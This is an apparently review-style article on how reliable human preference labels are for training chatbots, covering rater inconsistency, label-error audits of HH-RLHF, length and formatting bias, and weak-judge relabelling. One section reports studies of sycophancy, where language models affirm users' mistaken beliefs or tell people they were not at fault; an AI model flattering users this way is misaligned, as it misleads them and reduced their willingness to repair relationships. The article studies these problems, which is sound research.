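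Shifting use of the scale could also explain the greeting's scores. A rater could reasonably give a faultless but trivial reply 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because it is neither good nor bad, though a 10 is harder to defend. A rater whose use of the scale drifts like this will score inconsistently but may still choose consistently, because adding 30 points to every score doesn't change which of two replies scores higher. Score data may therefore make preference labels look less stable than they are.

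Rewording a request changed some scores a lot. On the three pairs of prompts that PluriHarms treats as equivalent, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 observations, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded one. These two prompts probably aren't equivalent, though. The first includes the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the second includes "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like engineering. Raters gave the first 79.6 on average and the second 64.7, so many seem to have noticed a difference.

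Embeddings don't help much to settle such cases. Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.417 between embedding similarity and people's ratings of how close two responses were in meaning. They used a different embedding model and compared responses rather than prompts, but there is no obvious reason to expect a much closer match here.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

If self-contradiction were pure noise, removing the least consistent raters should leave the average harm score about where it was. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it doesn't. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme:

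$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\mathrm{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

The numerator is the variance of rater $a$'s scores on prompts in theme $t$. The denominator is the average variance of the rater's scores on equally large sets of prompts, drawn at random from everything that rater scored. A value of 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters below the median on this measure gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than those above it, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was -0.65. Neither demographic traits nor political views predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so developers could not screen for inconsistency in advance.

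But this measure does not involve repeated items. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, as the two cat stories do. A rater who gives 100 to everything involving animal cruelty counts as consistent, while one who scores mild requests lower than severe ones counts as inconsistent and will also have a lower average. So the link between inconsistency and leniency could arise even if every rater would give the same scores a second time.

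This work reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took their majority verdict, with 50 points as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all raters, 17 prompts changed label when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Only the first count measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters. If the 18.6% combines both counts, which the published numbers don't make clear, removing inconsistent raters would flip about 11% of prompts. A flip also doesn't show which label was right, because dropping lenient raters for any reason would push some borderline prompts over the line.

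Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain their findings, because inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and because wording and type of content affect how often inconsistencies occur. This is a fair reply to the claim that a few careless raters cause the inconsistencies. It is less convincing about single judgments, since an attentive rater can still skim a greeting.

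A stronger objection is that statisticians can already handle unreliable raters, for instance by giving each one their own parameters in the Bradley-Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that an uninformative answer from a rater needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording. This seems right, provided someone can tell the two kinds of answer apart, which so far has required a researcher to read each case. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that standard noise models are badly suited to errors that lean towards leniency. This matters less for preference labels, because leniency towards both responses leaves the gap between them unchanged.

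They did not compare reward models trained with and without the inconsistent raters' labels, and they call it an open question whether filtering out those labels would improve a reward model.

### Scoring against choosing

Preference labels can also contradict each other when the question changes form. Bansal and colleagues had people score responses separately from 1 to 7, and had people choose between the same responses side by side. Both methods allowed ties. When they compared which response the scores favored with the direct choice for 500 pairs, the two methods gave different results on 59.4% of them.

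The mismatch rate overstates how often the two methods contradict each other, because in about three-quarters of the mismatches one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners on 14.2% of all pairs, or 34% of the pairs where both produced a winner. These mismatches also don't show raters contradicting themselves, because 13 people scored the responses and 13 others chose between them. Two people who both choose directly also pick different responses about three or four times in ten, so it is hard to tell how much of the 34% comes from changing the question and how much from changing the people.

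Raters' explanations suggest that how they are asked affects their judgments. For one pair of responses, raters who chose between the two directly preferred the second for its density and found the first dull. Raters who scored the responses marked the second down for being dense and for not following the instructions, and gave the first an average score.

How people judged the responses also affected which training data seemed to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both collected from GPT-3.5. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses and measured how often the picks beat a reference model's responses. When people judged by choosing, training on choices looked clearly better, improving the win rate by 11.2 percentage points compared with 5.3 for training on scores. When people judged by scoring, there was almost no difference,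 with improvements of 4.3 points for choices and 5.0 for scores.

### Opinions formed on the spot

Psychologists and political scientists met these problems long before anyone trained a chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on three older lines of research.

Political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer more or less at random. Later researchers suggested that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes survey results. Ghafouri and colleagues see such answers without an underlying opinion, known as non-attitudes, in the greeting scores.

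The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a ranking they already have. The same person can therefore answer differently on different days without being careless on either. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had described an example called the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher on a scale.

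The idea of non-attitudes probably applies least well to comparisons between two texts. A voter asked about an obscure policy may have nothing to go on, but a rater can see both responses. Ghafouri and colleagues say that such a comparison can be more direct than a question about abstract preferences, and that many raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Non-attitudes seem most likely when the form does not allow a tie and either the responses are nearly interchangeable or the rater knows nothing about the subject.

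Constructed preferences fit much better. Two responses usually have different merits, so the same rater may choose differently depending on whether they first notice the clear layout or a missing caveat. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A in 75% of contexts is a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object when the choice depends on something the model should not learn, such as which response came first.

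Preference reversals matter mainly where developers turn separate scores into preference labels, as Zhang and colleagues did with HelpSteer2. The resulting label may differ from the one the same raters would have given if they had seen the two responses together. Bansal and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but to confirm it, the same people would have to score the responses separately and also compare them side by side.

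Retests also don't detect differences in how raters interpret the criteria, a problem that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, yet each could repeat all their own choices.

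## How often do raters choose the worse response, and why?

Researchers need an external standard to show that a rater chose the worse response, so the evidence comes from studies that had one or something close to it. Some researchers used questions with checkable answers, such as arithmetic. Others had more careful people redo the raters' work, or changed the tone of responses and compared the mistakes raters noticed with the mistakes the responses contained.

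There is no good overall figure for ordinary chatbot conversations, most of which have no answer key. The closest estimate comes from a judge model, which classified between 15% and 20% of randomly chosen HH-RLHF labels as wrong, but judge models also make mistakes.

### When the chosen answer is false

Raters' mistakes seem easiest to detect in mathematics. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to find the HH-RLHF conversations about mathematics, then randomly selected 50. Three people checked the responses that the original raters had preferred and found that more than 40% gave a wrong answer. The researchers treat this as a labelling error rate of around 40%.

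With only 50 conversations, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 55%, and this share applies only to the dataset's mathematics conversations. More importantly, a false chosen answer does not make the label wrong, because the rejected answer may have been just as bad. Góral and colleagues print three of their examples, and only the first is clearly a labelling error.

| Question | Chosen response | Rejected response | Is the label wrong? |
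|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of 9 | 3.16 | 3 | Yes |
| Solve 23z + 3 = 10 | 0.7 | About 2.6 | No. Both are wrong, and 0.7 is closer to the true value of about 0.30 |
| 27 + 10 | Never gives the sum | Never gives the sum | The mathematics can't decide |

We can learn little about raters from the 40% figure alone, because it also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model gets each answer wrong with probability $q$, independently for the two responses, and the rater always picks a correct answer if there is one. The chosen answer is then wrong only when both are, which happens with probability $q^2$, or 42% if $q = 0.65$. A rater who chose at random would pick a wrong answer with probability $q$, so a model that fails 42% of the time would produce the same result. The audit is therefore consistent with both flawless and careless raters. To distinguish the two, we would need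 to count how often raters chose the wrong answer in pairs with exactly one correct answer.

### Labels that contradict similar labels

A much larger audit of HH-RLHF looked for labels that clash with the labels on similar prompts. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, showed a language model each of the 160,800 training comparisons and measured the probability it gave to the rater's choice. They then repeated this with a similar comparison and its label placed in front as an example, and calculated the change:

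$$\Delta_{i,j} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

$x_i$ is the comparison being tested, including its prompt and both responses, and $y_i$ is the rater's choice. The example is comparison $x_j$ with its label $y_j$. A strongly negative value means that the example lowered the model's probability for the rater's choice. The researchers averaged this value over the 15 most similar comparisons, rescaled it to allow for differences between topics, and flagged the 8,500 comparisons with the most extreme results. They included both extremes because a very high value usually meant that the model gave the rater's choice a very low probability without the examples.

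Next, they paired each flagged comparison with the neighbour that contradicted it most, and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether either label was wrong. Gemini found a contradiction in 41% of these pairs and marked the labels of 3,873 records as wrong. Some of these labels favoured an unhelpful evasion, and others favoured harmful instructions over a safe refusal.

The 3,873 records are 2.4% of the training set, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because Gemini reviewed only the most suspicious comparisons and their neighbours. In a control group of random comparisons, paired with neighbours in the same way, Gemini faulted 14.9%, compared with 32.4% of the flagged ones. Another random sample from the training set gave 19.7%, and one from the test set gave 18.4%. If Gemini's judgments are correct, roughly one HH-RLHF label in six is wrong. The agreement rate among the experts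 who compared research reports implies a similar error rate, 17%, if their errors were independent, but the tasks differ so much that the match may be luck.

It is hard to tell whether Gemini's judgments are right, because nobody relabelled the training comparisons by hand. For the test set, Song and colleagues also used two other judge models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. All three models agreed on only 48% of pairs. Of the 191 errors Gemini found in the test set, only 38 were confirmed by both other models. Song and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' different thresholds for calling a label wrong.

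HH-RLHF mixes helpfulness and harm comparisons, so two similar prompts can also have opposite labels even though both raters did what Anthropic asked. This may explain some of the cases in which a rater preferred harmful instructions to a refusal.

Some evidence suggests that the faulted labels are unusual. Song and colleagues trained a model with DPO on the whole dataset and checked how often it scored the rater's choice above the alternative. It did so for 71% of a clean comparison group but only 41% of the faulted records, although it had trained on both. For most of the faulted records, the model scored the rejected response higher because the other labels outweighed the faulted ones. Mistakes would have this effect, but so would honest choices by raters whose tastes differ from the majority's. When the researchers deleted the flagged comparisons before training, without consulting a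 judge model, accuracy on the original test labels rose only slightly in a single training run, from 68.5% to 68.8%.

### Confident mistakes

Neither audit can show why raters chose badly, so it helps to look at which mistakes raters notice. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought mattered.

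The ten errors were harmful content, bad grammar, overstepping what a chatbot can do, repetition, unnecessary refusal, wrong format, irrelevance, false statements, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. The researchers then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score and found that six had some effect. Unnecessary refusals lowered scores the most, while false statements and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. The other four errors appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, which is too rare to conclude much from the lack of a measured effect.

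The estimated effect of false statements is small, but it may be too low. The estimate depends on the first group having marked false statements correctly, and they agreed less about these than about any other error. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 for false statements and 0.94 for refusals. Random marking mistakes make an error look less important to the overall score than it is. Even if the effect really is small, a rater may have reasonably decided that a small inaccuracy mattered less than a refusal to answer.

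A second experiment gives better evidence of systematic error. Hosking and colleagues gave several models hidden instructions to respond authoritatively or cautiously, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, but this time the researchers also carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer false statements than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the response sounded authoritative and smaller when it sounded cautious.

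The crowdworkers reported more false statements in the cautious responses than in the ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. So the tone hid mistakes and also reversed the order in which raters would have ranked the two kinds of response for accuracy. The rater who trusted the confident reply about dogs and grapes made the same error.

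The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are imperfect, and changing the instruction changed the content of the responses as well as the tone. The instruction to be cautious also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, though the finding held whether or not they counted refusals. Raters scored responses instead of choosing between them, but we expect that a rater who misses a mistake when scoring a response would also miss it when comparing that response with another.

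How assertive a response sounded correlated strongly (0.68) with how good raters thought it was. This may be because confidence makes a response seem better, or because better responses seem more confident. The correlation can't show which, so the separate check of the errors matters.

### Agreeable mistakes

Raters also favour responses that tell people they are right, a tendency called sycophancy when a model shows it. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, compared truthful responses that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written responses that agreed with it. Both people and reward models of the kind usually used to train chatbots sometimes preferred the response that agreed with the false belief. These choices were errors if the question was which response was more accurate.

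The false responses were designed to be convincing, so the experiment shows that such errors happen but not how common they are in ordinary preference data. Sharma and colleagues also found that raters in the HH-RLHF preference dataset tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. This is consistent with the experiment, but users are often right, and a response that agrees with them is then not at fault.

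*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared how validating preferred and rejected responses were in three datasets (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment), taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. This is evidence against the idea that preference labels favour flattery everywhere, though they may still favour it on particular topics or among particular groups of raters.

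Personal advice is one area where raters may well choose the worse response. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and the community judged that they were. On average, 11 language models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran two experiments to find out what people thought of such responses.

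In one experiment, 804 people imagined being someone whom a community had blamed in a dispute. Each read a response that either took their side or agreed with the community. In a second experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was set either to affirm people's actions or not to. Participants in both experiments rated the affirming responses about 9% higher in quality. Those who received affirming responses were also more convinced that they were right, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 28% lower in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second.

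Each person in these experiments saw only one kind of response, so no one compared two, but the second experiment allows a rough estimate of preference. The affirming chatbot's quality ratings were 0.46 points higher on average on a seven-point scale, which is about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the confidence interval. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 59% chance that a person who talked to the affirming chatbot would give a higher quality score than a person who talked to the other one. The preference could be stronger or weaker if people compared the responses side by side.

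It is also less clear that people preferred the worse response here than it was with the falsehoods Sharma and colleagues studied. Reddit verdicts are themselves votes, and the conflicts people brought from their own lives had no verdict at all. The drop in willingness to make amends is a more concrete reason for concern, because people did not take this effect into account when they rated the response. Someone could be pleased with the advice that day and regret it later after losing a friend.

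### Long and well-formatted responses

The best-known feature of winning responses is that they tend to be longer. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and visitors compared the chatbots' responses without knowing which chatbot wrote which. The longer response won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

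A much larger set of votes comes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare anonymous chatbots. In *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), two academics and a member of the site's team analysed 137,293 decisive votes on conversations in French. After accounting for which models had written the responses, they found that responses with more bold text, greater length or a more varied vocabulary were more likely to win. A response's odds of winning were 11.0% higher when it used one standard deviation more bold text than the other, a fairly typical difference. The same difference in length was associated with 8.3% higher odds, and in vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. These effects are modest, as 11.0% higher odds turn an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning.

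Votes for longer responses should not be counted as errors, because a longer response may answer more of the question or explain a step that the reader needs. Better models may also write longer responses for unrelated reasons, so that length correlates with quality without causing it. In *RSI Arena*, the lowest-rated chatbots often gave very short responses. For one of them, 21% of responses were under 150 characters (about 25 words), which is too short for many of the questions that people ask. On the open questions in *HREF*, raters mostly favoured the shorter response, so the preference for length is not universal.

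Arenas try to separate length and formatting from the rest by adding them to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\Big)$$

As before, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the ratings of the two chatbots. $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their responses on some feature $f$, such as the amount of bold text, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. A chatbot that wins mainly when its responses are longer than its opponent's will have a lower rating under this model than under the plain one.

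This adjustment shows how much a ranking depends on presentation. In *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own version of the model scored 21 points higher than the best chatbot trained by an AI agent before adjustment, but the two were level afterwards. On Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more.

The adjustment can't show which ranking is closer to the truth. Suppose one chatbot always covers three cases where its rival covers one, and therefore writes more. The adjustment may treat part of its success as an effect of length, and so remove something readers were right to value. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for signs that adjusted rankings better reflect ability by comparing them with test scores that don't depend on votes. For the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation with the ranking was 0.72 before adjustment,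 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. On most other tests the adjusted rankings also agreed slightly less well, although the differences from adjusting for formatting were small enough to be due to chance.

Later results in *RSI Arena* also suggest that length and quality are hard to separate. Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. The agent with the lowest-rated chatbot raised the chatbot's median response length from 61 to 508 tokens (words or fragments of words). The chatbot's rating rose by 172 points relative to NVIDIA's model, even after adjustment for length and formatting, as we would expect if the old responses had been too short to be useful. Another chatbot's median response length fell from 519 to 305 tokens, and it kept its place near the top.

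To show that bold text or length misleads people, researchers need to vary it while keeping the content the same, as Zilinskas and colleagues point out, or look at pairs where an external check has shown the longer response to be wrong. Without either test, a preference for long responses is a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't show how many there are.

### Why raters miss the better response

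Haste is one plausible cause. Checking a claim takes more effort than noticing a refusal, and Hosking and colleagues expected raters to rely on features they could judge at a glance. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the organisers discarded 23% of ordinary votes, some because the voter had not had time to read both responses. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one response was off topic. Spotting an irrelevant response takes seconds, so passing an attention check doesn't show that someone read carefully enough to notice a false date.

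Haste can't explain everything. The 72% figure for longer responses comes from the votes left after the organisers removed the rushed ones. On Compar:IA, bold text mattered less to people who had exchanged several messages with the chatbots before voting. It was associated with 3.1% higher odds of a response being chosen, compared with 15.8% among people who voted after one message. Those who continued may have engaged more closely with the content, but because they chose to continue, they may also have differed from the others in what they wanted or asked.

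Raters also lack knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how American elections work has little chance of spotting the wrong number of electors. But not all the mistakes described here take an expert to catch, since few raters need help to see that the square root of 9 is 3. In Hosking and colleagues' second experiment, crowdworkers also missed cases where the response misrepresented the request. Many of the requests asked for a summary of a news article or a description of a product, so everything needed to catch the mistake was on the screen. This suggests a lack of effort or attention, at least for that kind of error. The researchers who caught the mistakes may have known more, tried harder or both, and the experiment doesn't show which.

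Some claims are hard to check however much a rater knows. Song and colleagues found signs of this in HelpSteer2, where raters had given top marks to some responses with invented citations and wrong calendar dates. They examined 70 suspicious pairs, each with a top-rated response and a similar low-rated one. Gemini confirmed 18 of these as contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 in a control group. A diligent rater could have looked up a citation in several minutes, but no rater can look up whether a user has described a quarrel with a sister fairly, because the rater hears only one side. More time or training would therefore not have told participants in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment whether the affirming response was right.

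When raters can't or don't check a response, their impression of one feature can affect how they judge the others. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more false statements and self-contradictions in it. Neither depends on the prompt, and the instructions had told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. They seem to have decided that the response was bad and then found faults to match. A confident tone could have the opposite effect and make the whole response seem competent. Raters influenced in this way would not feel that they were putting style above substance, because the substance would seem better to them too.

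Finally, raters may misjudge what the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination along a cliff edge or by a longer road inland. The cliff road is better only if the car never swerves. A rater who wants the right outcome and sees a short clip of each route clearly will still prefer the cliff road if they wrongly assume the car drives perfectly. Training on that label may produce a car that drives off the cliff.

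The researchers simulated this in a small grid with a goal and two deadly squares. They gave the simulated driver a fixed chance of moving at random and varied how much randomness the simulated rater assumed. A driver that never moved at random earned an average score of 7.92 when the rater knew this, but 3.47 when the rater assumed that half its moves were random. The reverse mistake also lowered the score, from -7.36 with a rater who knew that half the driver's moves were random to -8.45 with one who assumed none were.

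Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs change what real people choose. Before comparing pairs of driving videos, some participants saw the car drive well, some saw it crash, and others saw no introductory video. Both videos in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and riskier. Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious video more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and the analysis used only answers participants said they were extremely confident about, from 46 people in each group. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no introductory video.

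The same thing could plausibly happen with text. A rater who believes a chatbot looks up its sources may prefer the response with more citations, while one who knows it writes them from memory may prefer the response with none. But we can't estimate from driving videos how often that happens, and a rater's belief matters more in tasks where a small mistake by the model can ruin the outcome.

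## Can a weaker judge give a better label than a person?

Raters sometimes choose the worse response because they are in a hurry or hit the wrong button. A model trained on many raters' labels might choose better than the raters themselves, since a single mistake has little influence on what it learns. Tao and Li tested this with a very small model. When the model and the original rater disagreed, the model's choice was better 44.3% of the time by the researchers' measure of quality. The human labels were slightly more accurate overall by that measure, but larger models trained on either set of labels were about equally good.

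### A small model relabels half the data

Tao and Li used the small model, OPT-125M, as a weak judge, meaning one much less capable than the people or models it replaces. OPT-125M has 125 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model like GPT-4 may have trillions.

The researchers split about 100,000 HH-RLHF comparisons into two halves. They trained the weak judge on the human labels in the first half, using supervised fine-tuning to make it imitate the responses that raters had preferred, and then DPO on the comparisons. For the second half, they hid the human labels and gave each response its DPO score, which is high if DPO made the response more likely than it was after fine-tuning. They labelled the response with the higher score in each pair as preferred.

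They then trained larger models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on the second half. They trained one version of each model on the weak judge's labels and another on the raters' labels, using the same two steps for both.

Tao and Li compared the results using a gold reward model, a reward model that stands in for true quality. Other researchers had trained this 7-billion-parameter model on a large collection of preference labels. Since those labels are the same kind of judgments that are in question here, the model is not an external standard.

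### Who is right when they disagree?

The weak judge picked the same response as the rater on 60.6% of pairs. Two students who compared HH-RLHF responses in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study agreed with each other about as often, 59% of the time, with ties allowed.

In one of the disagreements, a user asked, "What kind of vegetables offer the most health benefits?" One reply lists kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, after a disclaimer that it doesn't come from a doctor. The other is a clarifying question about whether the user means health benefits or, more specifically, nutrients. The rater chose the clarifying question and the weak judge chose the list. The gold reward model gave the list 6.82 and the clarifying question 3.25. Most people would probably agree with the weak judge, although a rater who expected the conversation to continue might have wanted the chatbot to ask first.

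Across all the disagreements, the gold reward model scored the weak judge's choice higher in 44.3% of cases. Disagreements make up 39.4% of pairs, so we can work out how often each side wins:

$$0.394 \times 0.443 \approx 17.5\%, \qquad 0.394 \times 0.557 \approx 21.9\%$$

The weak judge has the better label on 17.5% of all pairs and the rater on 21.9%. On the rest, they chose the same response. The human labels are about 4.5 percentage points more accurate by this measure. Tao and Li also used GPT-4 to evaluate the disagreements. It preferred the weak judge's choice in 46% of them, which reduces the difference to about 3 points.

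If the two make their mistakes independently, these numbers also tell us how often each is right. Let $h$ be the rater's accuracy and $w$ the weak judge's:

$$h(1-w) = 0.219, \qquad w(1-h) = 0.175$$

The solution is $h \approx 0.75$ and $w \approx 0.71$. (A second solution has both wrong most of the time.) A quarter of the human labels would be wrong, somewhat more than the earlier estimates of about one in six. But the weak judge learned from these raters' labels and probably picked up some of their mistakes. If so, the two agree on the wrong response more often than they would if their errors were independent, and both are less accurate than these values.

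The gold reward model may also favour either the raters or the weak judge. It learned from a collection called Unified-Feedback, and Tao and Li do not say whether that collection includes HH-RLHF. If it does, the gold model may have trained on some of the labels it was used to evaluate, which would bias it towards the raters. But it would also have learned the average taste of the same group of people that the weak judge learned from, which would bias it towards the weak judge. We can't tell which effect is larger.

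In one of Tao and Li's examples, someone asks why weight affects tolerance to alcohol. The rater chose an answer stating that the body stores alcohol as fat. The weak judge chose one stating that studies suggest heavier people may tolerate alcohol less well. Both answers are wrong, since heavier people generally tolerate more alcohol and the body breaks it down instead of storing it. The gold reward model scored the weak judge's choice 8.05 and the rater's 6.66, so the example counts as a win for the weak judge.

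### Easy pairs and near-ties

Tao and Li conclude that the weak judge mostly errs when the responses are of similar quality. When the judge agreed with the rater, the response they preferred scored an average of 2.27 points higher than the other. When they disagreed, the judge's choice scored an average of only 0.36 points lower than the rater's.

Large gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a small average gap does not prove that these pairs were close. The gap in the vegetables example was 3.57 points. For better evidence, Tao and Li had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair ten times, using 100 pairs where the weak judge had matched the rater and 100 where it had not. On average, GPT-4 gave its more common answer 84% of the time in the first group and 66% in the second. Ten coin tosses would give about 62% on average, so GPT-4 was only slightly more consistent than chance in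 the second group.

In one of these pairs, a user asks why anyone would wear a life jacket to snorkel underwater. The weak judge chose a reply that explains what a life jacket is, and the rater chose one that suggests wearing it until the user feels comfortable in the water. GPT-4 picked each reply five times.

GPT-4's inconsistent answers show that it had no firm preference between the responses, but one response may still be better. For example, GPT-4 may give mixed answers when one response contains a false claim that it doesn't detect.

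### Do weak labels train better models?

The weak judge's labels seem to produce better models than the raters' labels, as measured by gold reward. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 4.84 with weak labels and 4.63 with human labels, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 6.91 with weak labels and 6.69 with human labels. Weak labels also did better on the TL;DR summaries and with three newer 7-billion-parameter models, where the difference was between 0.21 and 0.71 points.

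The comparisons on HH-RLHF largely share one division of the data and one set of weak labels, so a lucky set could affect many of them. Tao and Li therefore repeated the test on the smallest of the larger models with five other random divisions. The averages were 4.81 for weak labels and 4.67 for human labels, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The difference of 0.14 between the averages is inconclusive. Its standard error is about 0.23 if the reported variances really are variances, and about 0.08 if they are standard deviations. Comparing the two models within each run might show more, but only the averages are available.

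The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the models' responses to 100 test prompts. The models trained on weak labels won about half the time. With 100 prompts, a true win rate anywhere from about 40% to 60% could produce that result. So there is decent evidence that the two kinds of label were about equally useful, but little evidence that weak labels were better.

Much of the apparent advantage comes from the first training step, in which each larger model imitated the responses that its own labels marked as preferred. The two versions therefore already differed when DPO started. When Tao and Li skipped this step, the scores fell to 3.83 for weak labels and 3.77 for human labels, and the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.06.

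It matters a great deal which of the raters' labels are contradicted. Tao and Li tested this in an appendix by reversing a random 39.4% of the human labels, the same share as the weak judge had contradicted, and training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on the result. The table compares this with their main experiments. The gap is the average gold reward of the preferred responses minus that of the others. The gaps in the last two rows are approximate, and I derived them from the human labels' average.

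| Labels used for training | Labels that match the rater's | Gap in gold reward | Trained model's gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 1.52 | 4.63 |
| Weak judge | 60.6% | 1.23 | 4.84 |
| Weak judge, only where it matches the rater | 100% | 2.27 | 4.78 |
| Weak judge, only where it contradicts the rater | 0% | -0.36 | 4.01 |
| Human, with a random 39.4% reversed | 60.6% | about 0.3 | 3.91 |
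| Only the randomly reversed labels | 0% | about -1.5 | 1.53 |

Before any training, the model scored about 2.2. Randomly reversing labels lowered the trained model's score by 0.72 points compared with using the human labels. The weak judge disagreed with the human labels just as often, but using its labels didn't lower the score. Random reversals affect easy pairs as often as hard ones, so the model learns to avoid many responses that are plainly better, whereas the weak judge mostly gets the easy pairs right.

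Tao and Li were struck that training only on labels that contradicted the raters' still raised the model's score from 2.2 to 4.01. A model that starts at 2.2 can improve a lot just by imitating the responses the weak judge preferred, which had an average gold reward of 5.17, even though the responses the judge rejected averaged 5.53. The improvement therefore does not show that the judge was right on those pairs. To find out whose labels were better, we would need to train another model on the same pairs with the raters' labels, and Tao and Li do not report such a test.

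### How a model can outdo its labels

A model can be more accurate than its training labels because it doesn't learn each label separately. Suppose that nine comparisons are so alike that the model has to treat them the same way. In each, one reply answers the question and the other avoids it. The Bradley-Terry loss is then smallest when the model's predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose the answer, so the higher score goes to whichever kind of reply the majority chose. If each label is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

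$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

When each of nine independent labels is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 95% of the time. But when each is right only 40% of the time, as might happen if the false answer sounds confident and the true one sounds hesitant, the majority is right just 27% of the time. More labels strengthen both effects. With 99 labels, the majority is almost always right at 75% accuracy per label, and right about 2% of the time at 40%.

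A weak judge can therefore remove random errors, but it makes the systematic errors that most raters share, and makes them more consistently than the raters do. Suppose that raters are right 75% of the time on nine-tenths of pairs and 40% of the time on the rest. Their labels are 71.5% accurate overall, while a model that follows the majority of nine independent raters is 88% accurate. On the harder tenth of pairs, however, the model is right only about 27% of the time, compared with 40% for the raters.

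This model would match only about 71% of the raters' labels, because many of those labels are wrong. A low agreement rate with human labels is therefore poor evidence against a weak judge. But OPT-125M fell far short of the ideal and, if the gold reward model is a fair guide, was slightly less accurate than the raters. It is perhaps too small to recognise which comparisons are alike in the ways that matter.

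A majority vote also overrides people with less common tastes, so the new labels are more consistent than the old ones but no more correct for those people.

### When the teacher knows less than the student

Besides averaging, a model may also beat its labels because it has information that the labeller lacks. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong models on labels from weak ones. They wanted to know what would happen if people had to supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully understand.

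The researchers first trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct labels to see how well it could do. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

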